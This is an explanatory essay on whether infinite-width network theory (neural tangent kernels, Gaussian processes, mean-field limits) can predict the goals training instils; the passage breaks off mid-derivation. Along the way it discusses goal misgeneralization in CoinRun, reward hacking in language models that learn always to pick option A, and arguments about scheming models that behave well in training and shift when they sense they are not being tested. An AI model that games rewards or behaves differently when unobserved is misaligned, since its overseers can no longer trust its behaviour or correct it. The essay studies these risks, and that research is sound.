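# What infinite-width limits can and cannot tell us about which goals training instills

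## What an infinite-width limit is and what it means to instil a goal

An infinite-width limit describes how a neural network would behave if each of its layers had infinitely many neurons. Theorists study it because infinite systems are often easier to describe than large finite ones. The ideal gas law, for example, comes from a calculation with infinitely many particles, and it works well for the gas in an ordinary container. Neural networks simplify in a similar way, and since about 2018 a good part of the mathematical theory of deep learning has relied on these limits.

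An AI system can do everything its developers reward during training and then, once its circumstances change, competently bring about something they never wanted. AI safety researchers find it hard to predict which goal a given training process will instil, and they disagree about whether the mathematics of very wide networks helps.

### Networks, weights and width

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input, such as a picture, is a list of numbers x. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to the total. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the width N is the number of neurons in a layer. The values of the neurons in the middle layers for a given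 input are called hidden activations, or features. They form an internal description of the input, and the last layer computes the output from this description alone.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function scores how far the outputs lie from the desired ones, and gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps, each of which moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

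new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment and receives rewards instead of being given a list of correct outputs. Its weights change by the same kind of step, so that actions that led to reward become more likely. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the architecture, the objective and the update rule are explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight at every step. The number of interacting parts makes a theory difficult, and taking a limit is a way to remove that difficulty.

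### Dividing by √N and dividing by N

One hidden layer is enough to show the effect. Neuron i has a list of incoming weights wᵢ and a single outgoing weight aᵢ. The output is a sum over the neurons, multiplied by a factor s that keeps it from growing out of hand as N increases:

f(x) = s × [a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x)]

The two choices of s that matter are 1/√N and 1/N. Before training, the terms in the bracket have random signs and mostly cancel, so N terms of size about one add up to only about √N. Dividing by √N therefore gives an initial output of about one at any width, which makes it the natural choice for an untrained network. Dividing by N gives an initial output of about 1/√N, which approaches zero as the network widens.

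During training the terms stop cancelling, because gradient descent moves every neuron in whichever direction reduces the loss, and the changes add up. Suppose a network of 10,000 neurons has to raise its output on some input by 1. If s is 1/√N, or 1/100, each neuron's term has to rise by only 0.01, since 10,000 × 0.01 ÷ 100 = 1. If s is 1/N, each term has to rise by 1. With a million neurons, the required rise drops to 0.001 when s is 1/√N but is still 1 when s is 1/N.

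So under division by √N, the output of a very wide network can change as much as the task requires without any single neuron changing appreciably. The features at the end of training are the ones supplied by the random starting weights. The network also becomes linear in its weights. Moving a neuron's weights by a small distance d changes its term by an amount proportional to d, plus a correction of order d². With d around 1/√N, the N corrections add up to about one at most, and dividing by √N makes them vanish as well. The network is then a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input, and training chooses only the weighting. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Because the functions are fixed, so is the neural tangent kernel, which determines how a training step on one input changes the output for another.

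If we divide by N, each neuron has to move a distance that does not shrink with width. The corrections stay as large as the leading terms, and the hidden activations for a given input still change in the limit. This is called feature learning, or the rich regime. Dividing by N also shrinks the gradient that reaches each neuron, so the learning rate has to grow to compensate, as Huang and Deng (2026) mention in their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. Theorists call the result the mean-field limit because they describe the population of neurons by a distribution that changes during training.

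Whether a network becomes lazy depends on how its output is scaled, not on width alone. Chizat and colleagues proved that almost any smooth model becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor α, provided the output starts at zero and the loss is rescaled to match. Over a fixed stretch of training, the weights then move by order 1/α, and the outputs stay within order 1/α of the linear model's. Dividing the output by √N instead of N is a case of this, since it makes the output √N times larger. For networks with one hidden layer, they also showed that any s that shrinks more slowly than 1/N leads to laziness as N grows. An infinite-width limit is therefore defined only once the scaling rule is specified.

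Deep networks behave in much the same way, except that finite ones can fall anywhere between the lazy and rich extremes. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) derives this non-rigorously for a three-layer linear network and checks the conclusions on an image classifier. In a hidden layer of width N, the activations form a vector of length about √N. If training is to be stable and every layer is to contribute, a training step can move that vector by about Nʳ, where the experimenter can choose any r from 0 to 1/2. At a width of 10,000, r = 0 moves the features by roughly 1% of their size, r = 1/4 by roughly 10%, and r = 1/2 by an amount comparable to the features themselves. At infinite width the relative change is zero for every r below 1/2, so only r = 1/2, the maximal update parametrization, still learns features. A network with r = 1/4 would therefore count as lazy in the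 limit even though its features move by about a tenth of their size at a width people use, which is a reason to be careful about inferring a finite network's behavior from either extreme.

An experiment with two-dimensional inputs, which Simon and colleagues reproduce from the paper by Chizat and colleagues, shows the contrast. A "teacher" network with three neurons generates the correct outputs, and a "student" network learns to match them in two runs, both at width 200. Each neuron's incoming weights are two numbers, so one can draw them as an arrow in the plane. The student's output is the sum over its neurons times α/200. With α = 0.1, the arrows grew a good deal and gathered around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, they hardly moved, although the loss fell. Dividing the sum by the width N corresponds to α = 1, and dividing by √N corresponds to α of about 14, so the two runs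 lie somewhat beyond the two standard rules.

In the original version, with 20 neurons and 15 training points, Chizat and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights instead of the multiplier. Both students reached a training loss near zero but differed away from the training points. When they moved to 100-dimensional inputs and increased the number of neurons, the error on fresh inputs stayed close to zero under division by N but became large under division by √N.

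The regime can also change the kind of solution a network finds. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) compares lazy and rich versions of one simple architecture at telling "same" from "different". The rich networks developed a representation of abstract sameness in their hidden weights, and with enough training symbols they reached the best possible test accuracy. The lazy networks could not form this representation and relied on statistical associations instead. They needed a lot of data and were sensitive to the input dimension.

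Such networks differ because of inductive bias, which is a training method's tendency to pick some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Its sources include the scaling rule, the architecture, the optimizer and the starting weights.

### A goal defined by behaviour

For a system that acts, the functions among which inductive bias selects can amount to different goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a model's behaviour in some setting as consistent with a goal if the model does well at the corresponding task there without further tuning. A goal in this sense is what the behaviour reliably brings about. The model need not have a desire or an inner representation of the goal, and a definition that required finding one would be hard to apply. Several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour, and telling them apart requires testing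 the model in settings where they would lead to different behaviour.

The usual example is an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, a single coin lies at the far right, and touching any obstacle in between is fatal. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A program generates an unlimited supply of levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

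*CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, reports that a standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% a baseline agent managed. Agents often pick up the coin simply because it is on their way. The paper suggests it is plausible that the remaining gap comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Langosco and colleagues similarly compared their own agent with a policy that cannot see the coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than that policy would, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behaviour.

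Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: the agent remains competent in the new environment but earns little reward there, and appears to optimize something other than what its designers rewarded. This differs from a loss of competence, in which the agent gets stuck or moves aimlessly. To distinguish the two precisely, they compare two explanations of a recorded path. One treats the path as the work of an agent pursuing some reward function, and the other treats it as the output of an unoptimized policy, which they call a device. If test reward is low and the path is more probable under the agent explanation, they classify the case as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to the goal's old location was an agent. For a policy that had memorized its route and got lost, the probability was 0.07. They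 concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments and that it is hard to say which objectives to consider.

It also differs from giving the wrong reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same coin example, reserves the term goal misspecification for cases where the goal that developers or users set is a poor proxy for what they intend. In CoinRun the reward was correct in every level of the game, but the agent learned the wrong goal from it.

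Even "run to the end of the level" is only one reading of what the agent learned. In training the coin always lay next to a wall, so "go to the wall" also fits the agent's behaviour. To distinguish the two readings, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. Yet the critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The goal inferred from an agent's behaviour always depends on which tests people run, and two parts of one system can indicate different goals.

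### Why the training data cannot settle the matter

On every training level, an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads right end up in the same place with the same reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this. A level fails to distinguish a proxy goal from the true goal if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level gives no training signal against the proxy.

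A few distinguishing levels may not help either. Suppose they make up a share α of training, and training stops at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no greater than ε, some policy that training would accept pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and does badly by the true goal. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they do not model inductive bias. In practice a small share may be enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, their agent went for it far more reliably.

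*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for systems that answer questions. No training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, meaning one that reports what it believes. If the human evaluators make no mistakes during training, a system that gives whatever answer they would judge to be true can receive the same feedback as an honest one.

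Something other than the data must therefore determine which of these goals training instils. Shah and colleagues name inductive bias and chance, which includes the random starting weights. Langosco and colleagues attribute the result mostly to inductive bias, and expect training to favour proxies that are simpler to learn or give more frequent reward. "Move right" is simpler to learn because it does not require the agent to recognize a coin.

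With language models, one can hold the training data fixed and vary the learner. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained ten models on them with reinforcement learning. The correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward. They then tested the models with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, about what guessing would give. A copy trained on shuffled options scored 67%. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

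In about 29% of its test answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B worked out the correct number in its written reasoning and then picked the wrong letter, so the small models had not simply forgotten their mathematics. It is debatable whether "choose A" counts as a goal, since Shah and colleagues want the task that a goal describes to be non-trivial, and this one barely is. But the experiment does isolate the role of the learner, although the models differed in their earlier training as well as in their size and design. When training starts from a pretrained model, inductive bias includes everything that the earlier training left in the weights.

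### What a theory would have to predict

To be informative about goals, a theory has to predict, from a description of the training process, how a network will behave on inputs where the candidate goals disagree, before anyone has run the test. Much of what can be proved about wide networks doesn't meet this requirement. A theorem that training drives the loss to zero holds equally for the agent that seeks the coin and the agent that runs right. So does an accurate forecast of the average score on new levels, as long as the coin in those levels is still at the end. If the theory is about infinite networks, its prediction also has to hold for finite ones.

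Some evidence suggests that behaviour of this kind is regular enough to predict. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not specified what an agent should do with most of these pairs. Even so, when Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs held back from the fitting. They describe the wider problem as finding a map from training history to preferences. Their solution is a small model fitted to the behaviour of such agents, whereas someone using an infinite-width limit would have to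 derive the map from the mathematics of training.

There are three main views on whether infinite-width limits can tell us which goals training instils. On the kernel view, one can compute a wide network's inductive bias, and so its likely goals, from its state before training. On the feature-learning view, real networks approximate infinite ones that learn features, so limits with feature learning can explain what a network comes to pursue. On the sceptical view, width limits describe aggregate quantities, such as average error, and leave out whatever determines whether a network pursues the coin or the end of the level.

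## The case that a wide network's preferences can be computed before training

The kernel view rests on two mathematical results about lazy networks, one describing the functions that untrained networks compute and the other describing how gradient descent changes those functions. Both are exact at infinite width, but it is less clear whether they apply to goals.

### Random wide networks as Gaussian processes

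In the network with one hidden layer discussed earlier, the output is a sum over N neurons divided by √N. Before training, the terms of this sum at a single input x are independent random numbers that average zero. By the central limit theorem, once N is large, the output at x follows a normal distribution around zero over random draws of the weights. The outputs at two inputs x and x′ follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, and the same holds for any finite list of inputs. Mathematicians call a random function with this property a Gaussian process.

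Since the average output is zero everywhere, the covariance between the outputs at each pair of inputs describes the process completely. If the outgoing weights have variance 1, it is

K(x, x′) = the average of σ(w·x) × σ(w·x′) over random incoming weights w

Radford Neal showed this for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and groups led by Jaehoon Lee and Alexander Matthews extended it to deep networks in 2018. The extension goes layer by layer. Each neuron in the second layer adds up many neurons from the first, so its total is also a Gaussian process, and the covariance of those totals goes into the same kind of average to give the covariance for the next layer. For ReLU networks the average has a closed form, which St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use throughout. If two inputs have correlation ρ at one layer, their correlation at the next is

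h(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ × arcsin ρ] / π + ρ/2

Two perpendicular inputs start with a correlation of 0. The correlation rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 as the network gets deeper.

The covariance is enough to make predictions without any training. Suppose K is 1 for each of two inputs with itself and 0.99 between them, and we have one label, which is 1 for the first input. Among random networks that output 1 at the first input, the outputs at the second average 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so an output of −1 there would lie 14 standard deviations from the average.

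### Training as regression with a fixed kernel

Gradient descent does not draw networks at random and discard the bad ones, so the kernel view also needs an account of training. Take the squared-error loss, which is half the sum of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the training examples, and let the steps be very small. Each weight θ then changes at the rate

−Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) × ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θ

The output at any input x depends on all the weights. Multiplying each weight's rate of change by its effect on f(x), and adding up, gives

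rate of change of f(x) = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) × (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where Θ(x, x′) is the sum over all weights of ∂f(x)/∂θ × ∂f(x′)/∂θ. This is the neural tangent kernel.

The derivation so far holds for a network of any width, but Θ generally changes as the weights move. Dividing by √N prevents this when N is large. Each derivative then has a factor of 1/√N, so each product has a factor of 1/N, and Θ becomes an average over N neurons. As N grows, this average approaches the same value for every random draw of the weights. Each neuron also moves by only about 1/√N during training, so the average stays at its initial value. Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved this for deep networks in 2018. They also found a recursion for the limiting kernel. At each layer, it multiplies the previous layer's Θ by a factor for the slope of σ and adds the new layer's covariance.

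With Θ constant, the equation has an exact solution. On the training inputs, Θ is a square table of numbers, and its eigenvectors are patterns of error that shrink independently of one another. After time t, the share of a pattern that remains is

exp(−λt)

where λ is its eigenvalue. At t = 5, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 1 retains 0.7% of its initial error, while a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.01 retains 95%. The slower pattern needs until t = 500 to reach 0.7%.

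For example, if two training inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.99 with each other, an error that is the same on both has eigenvalue 1.99, and an error that is opposite on the two has eigenvalue 0.01. Training quickly fits what their labels have in common, but takes 199 times as long to fit the difference between them.

If training continues until the errors are gone, the output at a new input x is

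f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where X stands for the training inputs, y for their labels and f₀ for the network before training. Apart from the initial output, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the kernel. Statisticians call this kernel regression and used it long before deep learning.

The formula also connects the two results. If gradient descent trains only the last layer, K replaces Θ, and the trained network is exactly a random draw from the Gaussian process conditioned on the training data. If it trains every layer, Θ and K differ, so trained networks follow a different distribution from the conditioned Gaussian process. In both cases, anyone who knows the architecture, the starting distribution and the training set can calculate the distribution of trained networks before training.

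### From a kernel to a goal

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* (2022), a tutorial from a training programme for alignment researchers, applies this to the CoinRun agent. The kernel precisely describes whatever in the network determines the choice between "go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level". The method is to choose some test inputs on which the two goals require different outputs, write down both sets of outputs, and compute which set is more probable, given the training labels, under a Gaussian process with the NTK as its covariance.

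The kernel's eigenvectors, taken over the training and test inputs together, let us compare how probable different sets of outputs are. We split a proposed set of outputs into components along the eigenvectors, square each component, divide it by its eigenvalue, add up the results and halve the total to get a score. Outputs with higher scores are less probable. A component of size 1 adds 0.5 to the score if its eigenvalue is 1 and 50 if its eigenvalue is 0.01, which makes the second about 3 × 10²¹ times less probable than the first.

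Now suppose that two screens from the game differ only in where the coin is, and that their kernel value is 0.99 (a made-up number) because nearly all the pixels agree. If the agent has learned to run right on the first screen, kernel regression predicts, by the same calculation as before, that it will also run right on the second. The kernel view therefore offers an explanation of why the agent ran past the coin, and we could have worked it out before training the agent.

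But the prediction depends heavily on the architecture. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that as a ReLU network gets deeper, its kernel, rescaled so that each input has a value of 1 with itself, approaches 1/4 for every pair of different inputs, however similar they are. With those values, and ignoring the initial output, the formula gives the same answer for every new input, the sum of the n training labels divided by n + 3. An extremely deep lazy network would therefore respond to any new situation with roughly the average of its training labels. They avoid this by limiting the depth and stopping training early, so a prediction about goals would have to take both into account.

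The tutorial sums up its use for alignment as "unfortunately, not too much". In its example, a small network with one-dimensional inputs, the later eigenvectors were sine waves, and a question such as whether a network is deceptive is hard to express in terms of sine waves. The tutorial proposes more tractable questions, such as whether the kernel value is higher between a lion in snow and a husky in snow than between a lion in snow and a lion in grass.

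Even a simple check of the method gave partly wrong predictions. In the comments, one of the people behind *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* describes training a three-layer ReLU network on five data points and comparing its curve with the kernel's prediction. The kernel correctly predicted a bump at one location but made it far too high, and at another location it predicted a value on the wrong side. The commenter suspected a mistake in the implementation or in their understanding of the theory. This is weak evidence against the theory, which is exact only for infinite width, but it shows that predictions of this kind are easy to get wrong even in one dimension.

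Reinforcement learning raises a further difficulty because the regression formula assumes a fixed list of inputs and labels, but the screens an agent sees in a game depend on how it behaves.

### Random weights and simple functions

The calculation above needs an explicit list of test inputs. Ard Louis, a physicist at Oxford, and his colleagues argue more generally that random weights favour simple functions of any kind. Their work addresses a puzzle about deep networks, which usually have far more weights than training examples. In his talk *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Louis recalls John von Neumann's joke that with four parameters he could fit an elephant. With so many weights, an enormous number of functions fit the training data, and most of these are useless on new inputs, but deep networks tend to find ones that generalize well.

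Their explanation starts from the untrained network. When weights are random, some functions come up far more often than others because many more settings of the weights produce them. A function that comes up often must have a short description. If it has probability P, a code can identify it with about log₂(1/P) bits, on top of a fixed description of the network and its starting distribution. A function that comes up once in a thousand draws needs only about ten bits beyond that fixed part. The bias toward simple functions has to be strong to matter, because each additional bit of description roughly doubles the number of functions. Unless each function's probability at least halves with each bit, complex functions will together be more likely than simple ones.

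Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the claim that gradient descent finds functions about as often as random sampling would. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a random part of the data. They compared the probability that a network trained with SGD ends up computing a given function with the probability that a network with random weights computes it, given that the network fits the training data. The second probability is the Bayesian posterior, with the random starting weights as the prior.

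They trained networks repeatedly on images of handwritten digits, images of clothing and film reviews, using SGD and variants such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Since no two trained networks compute exactly the same function, they grouped networks that gave the same labels to 100 held-out inputs. With two possible labels per input, there are still 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, or about 10³⁰. Drawing random weights until a network happened to fit the data would have taken far too long, so they estimated the second probability from the Gaussian process.

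The two probabilities were correlated over many orders of magnitude, most closely for the most frequent functions. Training for longer after the network fitted the data made little difference, and the choice of optimizer had a small effect. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD contributes much less to good generalization than the bias present in random weights. *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, a summary of the group's work, presents this as a candidate for a general theory of why deep networks generalize.

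This is the best experimental support for the kernel view, but it isn't enough to support a prediction about goals. The held-out inputs came from the same source as the training data, whereas candidate goals lead to different behaviour on inputs of a different kind. Agreement over many orders of magnitude can also hide errors that matter here. If random sampling gives two goals equal chances and SGD favours one by a factor of ten, the other's chance falls from 50% to 9%, yet a factor of ten is barely visible on a plot that spans 30 orders of magnitude. Finally, the tasks were small, and the Gaussian process was used in place of sampling real networks.

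The coding argument shows that functions with a large share of the weight settings are simple, but not that every simple function has a large share. Inferring that a network will learn a goal because the goal is simple requires the second claim, which is false for ordinary notions of simplicity. The parity function, which reports whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, takes one short line of code, yet *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* gives it as an example of something neural networks find hard to learn. Copying a string of bits is even simpler, but a fully connected network trained only on odd binary numbers will not reliably copy even ones, because the last bit was always 1 in training.

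"Simple" would have to mean "common among random networks of this architecture", and we would have to calculate or measure how common coin-seeking behaviour is. We can't infer what share of a network's weight settings produce it from the fact that "pursue the coin" is a short phrase in English.

### Counting goals and weighing them

Arguments about scheming already rely on priors of this kind, usually without calculating them. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a scheming model as one that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. According to the counting argument for expecting such models, a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. If the reward is for gold coins, the model has to value gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or reward itself. A scheming model could value paperclips,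 staples or happiness over all time, because any of these would give it a reason to behave well until training is over. There are therefore more ways to be a high-scoring schemer than a high-scoring non-schemer, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith does not accept this inference as it stands. It would hold if training were equally likely to pick each model, but schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that may affect which one SGD selects. Similarly, if you do not know whether Bob prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food, the number of each kind of restaurant nearby is only loosely relevant to where he went for dinner. Carlsmith also notes that the space of goals seems to be infinite, so the argument needs a measure on that space rather than a count. He gives more weight to a looser version, in which the many routes to scheming make it worth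 taking seriously unless there is a reason to think training avoids it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions with a parody. They take a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all 992 examples is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Practically all of these functions give wrong answers almost everywhere else. By the logic of counting, the network should have memorized its examples and failed on new ones, but it generalized.

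Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do badly on held-out data. These networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, and their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5%.

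The parody refutes arguments that give every function equal probability, but defenders of the counting argument pointed out in the comments that it does not refute arguments that weigh each function by how many weight settings produce it. Generalizing functions can be more likely under this measure even though they are vastly outnumbered. The counting and simplicity arguments then become the same argument, because a behaviour that fewer weights can specify leaves more weights free to take any value, and each free bit doubles the number of settings that produce the behaviour.

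This repair makes the argument coherent but removes most of its force, because nobody has calculated the relevant shares for schemers and non-schemers. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of the argument, which is that if Xs greatly outnumber Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. A network's prior might well provide such a reason. Including a few levels with the coin moved in training was enough to improve the CoinRun agent's behaviour, even though many strange policies would also have fitted those levels, which suggests that the prior sometimes does provide one.

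People have proposed biases both for and against scheming. Carlsmith discusses the possibility that schemers have simpler goals, which would favour them. He thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires probably matters more, though he is unsure that either effect is large. He also suspects that the order in which a model acquires its abilities makes a difference, and the sampling picture leaves out that order.

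Belrose and Pope appeal to a bias similar to the one the kernel calculations show. They argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when subtle signs suggest it can get away with misbehaving. The argument is a good one if the network is lazy. If a test and a real opportunity to misbehave have a kernel value of 0.99, and no training example calls for different behaviour in the two cases, kernel regression gives nearly the same output for both.

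But how subtle a cue is depends on the kernel. Language models routinely change an answer from yes to no when the word "not" is added to a question, so training can make them very sensitive to small differences in the input. A model with a feature that represents whether it is being tested could respond as differently to test and non-test situations as it would to two obviously different inputs. The argument from smoothness therefore holds only if the network's features don't change during training.

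### Fixed features and the data they require

Commenters on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* disagreed about whether this matters. One objected that intermediate neurons in real networks come to detect things such as curves and dogs' noses, which the tangent kernel cannot explain. Another replied that Bayesian inference never learns features either, and only reweights hypotheses that were there from the start. This commenter argued that if some prior reproduced the way neural networks generalize, it would be a useful theory even if it had no neurons in it.

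The reply is right that a theory can predict a network's behaviour without describing its interior. But the fact that some adequate prior exists doesn't show that the NTK is that prior. The first commenter's best evidence was that training on one task often helps with a related one. In the lazy limit, earlier training changes only f₀, the output the regression starts from, and not the kernel, so a network that has learned to recognize eyes for one purpose gains little when it needs to recognize them for another.

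A toy model shows why fixed features can also require a lot of data. Suppose there are d training examples with labels of +1 or −1. A share p of the neurons in the last hidden layer match every label, while the others are +1 or −1 at random. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. In a very wide layer, this solution gives each neuron a weight proportional to its agreement with the labels, which is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches. The agreement is d for a neuron that matches every label and around √d in size, positive or negative, for a random one.

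A neuron's contribution to the fit is its weight times its agreement. With d examples, this product is proportional to d² for a perfect neuron and about d for a random one. If a fraction p of the neurons are perfect, together they outweigh the random ones only if p × d² is greater than (1 − p) × d, or roughly if d is greater than 1/p. With 1,000 examples and one perfect neuron in a million, the perfect neurons supply about 0.1% of the fit. If a useful feature requires 40 random binary choices to come out right, p is 2⁻⁴⁰ and the network needs about a trillion examples, while a learner that ranked whole programs by length would need on the order of 40.

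The toy model overstates how much data is needed to learn smooth patterns, because real random neurons give similar values to similar inputs. But its conclusion applies to goals that depend on an intricate intermediate quantity, such as whether a coin is anywhere on the screen. A lazy network may contain neurons that happen to compute this, but it will mostly use a vast number of others that correlate with the right answer on the training levels.

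Sernau (2024) argues in *Infinite Width Models That Work* that frozen features are not the problem, because an infinitely wide layer already contains every feature that training could have produced. The last layer can therefore imitate feature learning by giving more weight to some neurons and less to others. The proof describes the features by their density at each point in the space of possible features. Moving the features changes this density, and multiplying the outgoing weights by a suitable factor at each point has the same effect on the output. This requires the density to be smooth and to cover the whole space.

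This establishes that a frozen network can represent the same functions as one that learns features. Sernau also argues that gradient descent on the last layer can find the same improvements, because both kinds of training stop at the same points. But when many functions fit the data perfectly, all of them are possible stopping points, so the two methods can still end at different functions. If training gathers all of a network's neurons in a region that initially held a share p of them, a frozen network can imitate the result only by multiplying the last-layer weights in that region by 1/p and setting the rest to zero. The average squared weight then grows by a factor of 1/p, which is a million if p is one in a million. Gradient descent from zero favours small squared weights, so it will usually fit the data some other way.

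Sernau replaced the MLP blocks in a six-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models. These blocks process each position in the text separately. After 40,000 training steps on web text, the version with standard NTK blocks had a higher loss than a version with ordinary blocks whose features were frozen, so fixed features can't explain all of the NTK's disadvantage. Sernau attributes the gap between these two versions to the optimizer, because the standard NTK imitates plain SGD, and a new kernel that imitates Adam closely matched the frozen version at a range of widths. Sernau expects both the new kernel and the frozen version to match ordinary blocks with trainable features at infinite width, but left that test for later. Sernau measured only the loss, and two models with the same loss can behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs.

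St-Arnaud and colleagues defend the NTK in another way, by arguing that lazy networks do learn features if one looks at a layer as a whole. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text and measured how far the last hidden layer moved. At a width of 10,000, the vector of activations moved 4.9 on average, and the neuron that moved furthest changed by 0.096. At a width of 30,000, the figures were 10.6 and 0.138. They take this as a sign that individual neurons stay close to their starting values while the layer as a whole does not.

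In the lazy limit, however, the distance moved by the whole layer should level off as the width grows, and the change in each neuron should shrink by a factor of about 1.7 when the width triples. Both figures rose instead, but measurements at two widths that move away from the predicted pattern cannot show what happens at infinite width. The accompanying theorem proves that the similarity between two inputs' hidden activations changes during training, but it keeps the last hidden layer at a finite width while the other layers become infinite. If that layer's width also goes to infinity, its movement relative to its size goes to zero, as in any lazy network.

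They also dispute a well-known experiment in which word representations from an infinitely wide lazy network scored close to zero on word analogies. That network had a single hidden layer and no nonlinearity, and each word's input code was unrelated to every other word's, so its features could only be random. This criticism is fair. With ReLU neurons and a second hidden layer, different words start out with correlated features. But those correlations come from the architecture and do not yet reflect which words have similar meanings. The measurements of movement also do not show whether training the wider networks would have improved their score on the analogies.

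## The case that limits with feature learning describe real networks

A lazy network can only reweight the features that its random starting weights supply, so we cannot use it to explain how a network learns to detect coins or walls. On the feature-learning view, this limitation comes from dividing by √N, not from taking the width to infinity. If we divide by N, or follow the corresponding rule for deep networks, the infinite network learns features during training, and its equations describe which ones.

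### A network as a population of neurons

Four groups worked out this limit for one hidden layer in 2018. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, start from the average squared error. Write θ for all the weights of one neuron and φ(x; θ) = aσ(w·x) for its term in the sum, so that the output f(x) is the average of φ(x; θᵢ) over the N neurons. Expanding the square gives

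average of (y − f(x))² = average of y² + (2/N) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ)

V(θ) = −(average of y × φ(x; θ))

U(θ, θ′) = average of φ(x; θ) × φ(x; θ′)

where the unlabelled averages run over the data. V is low for a neuron that correlates with the target y, so it pulls neurons toward useful positions. U is high for two neurons that do the same job, so it pushes them apart.

Gradient descent moves each neuron down the slope of V(θ) plus the average of U(θ, θ′) over all the other neurons θ′. If we substitute the definitions, this sum becomes

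Ψ(θ) = −(average of (y − f(x)) × φ(x; θ))

Each neuron therefore moves to correlate better with the whole network's remaining error, and the other neurons affect it only through f. Suppose every neuron already computes the right feature g(x), whose average square is 1, and only the outgoing weights a still have to grow until their average m reaches 1. Then every a grows at a rate proportional to 1 − m. When m is 0.9, each weight grows at a tenth of the rate it had when m was 0, whatever its own value.

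Since the order of the neurons doesn't matter, we can replace the list of N neurons with a density ρ(θ), which gives the share of neurons near each point θ. Neurons move continuously, so the density at a point changes only through neurons flowing in and out:

rate of change of ρ = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ)

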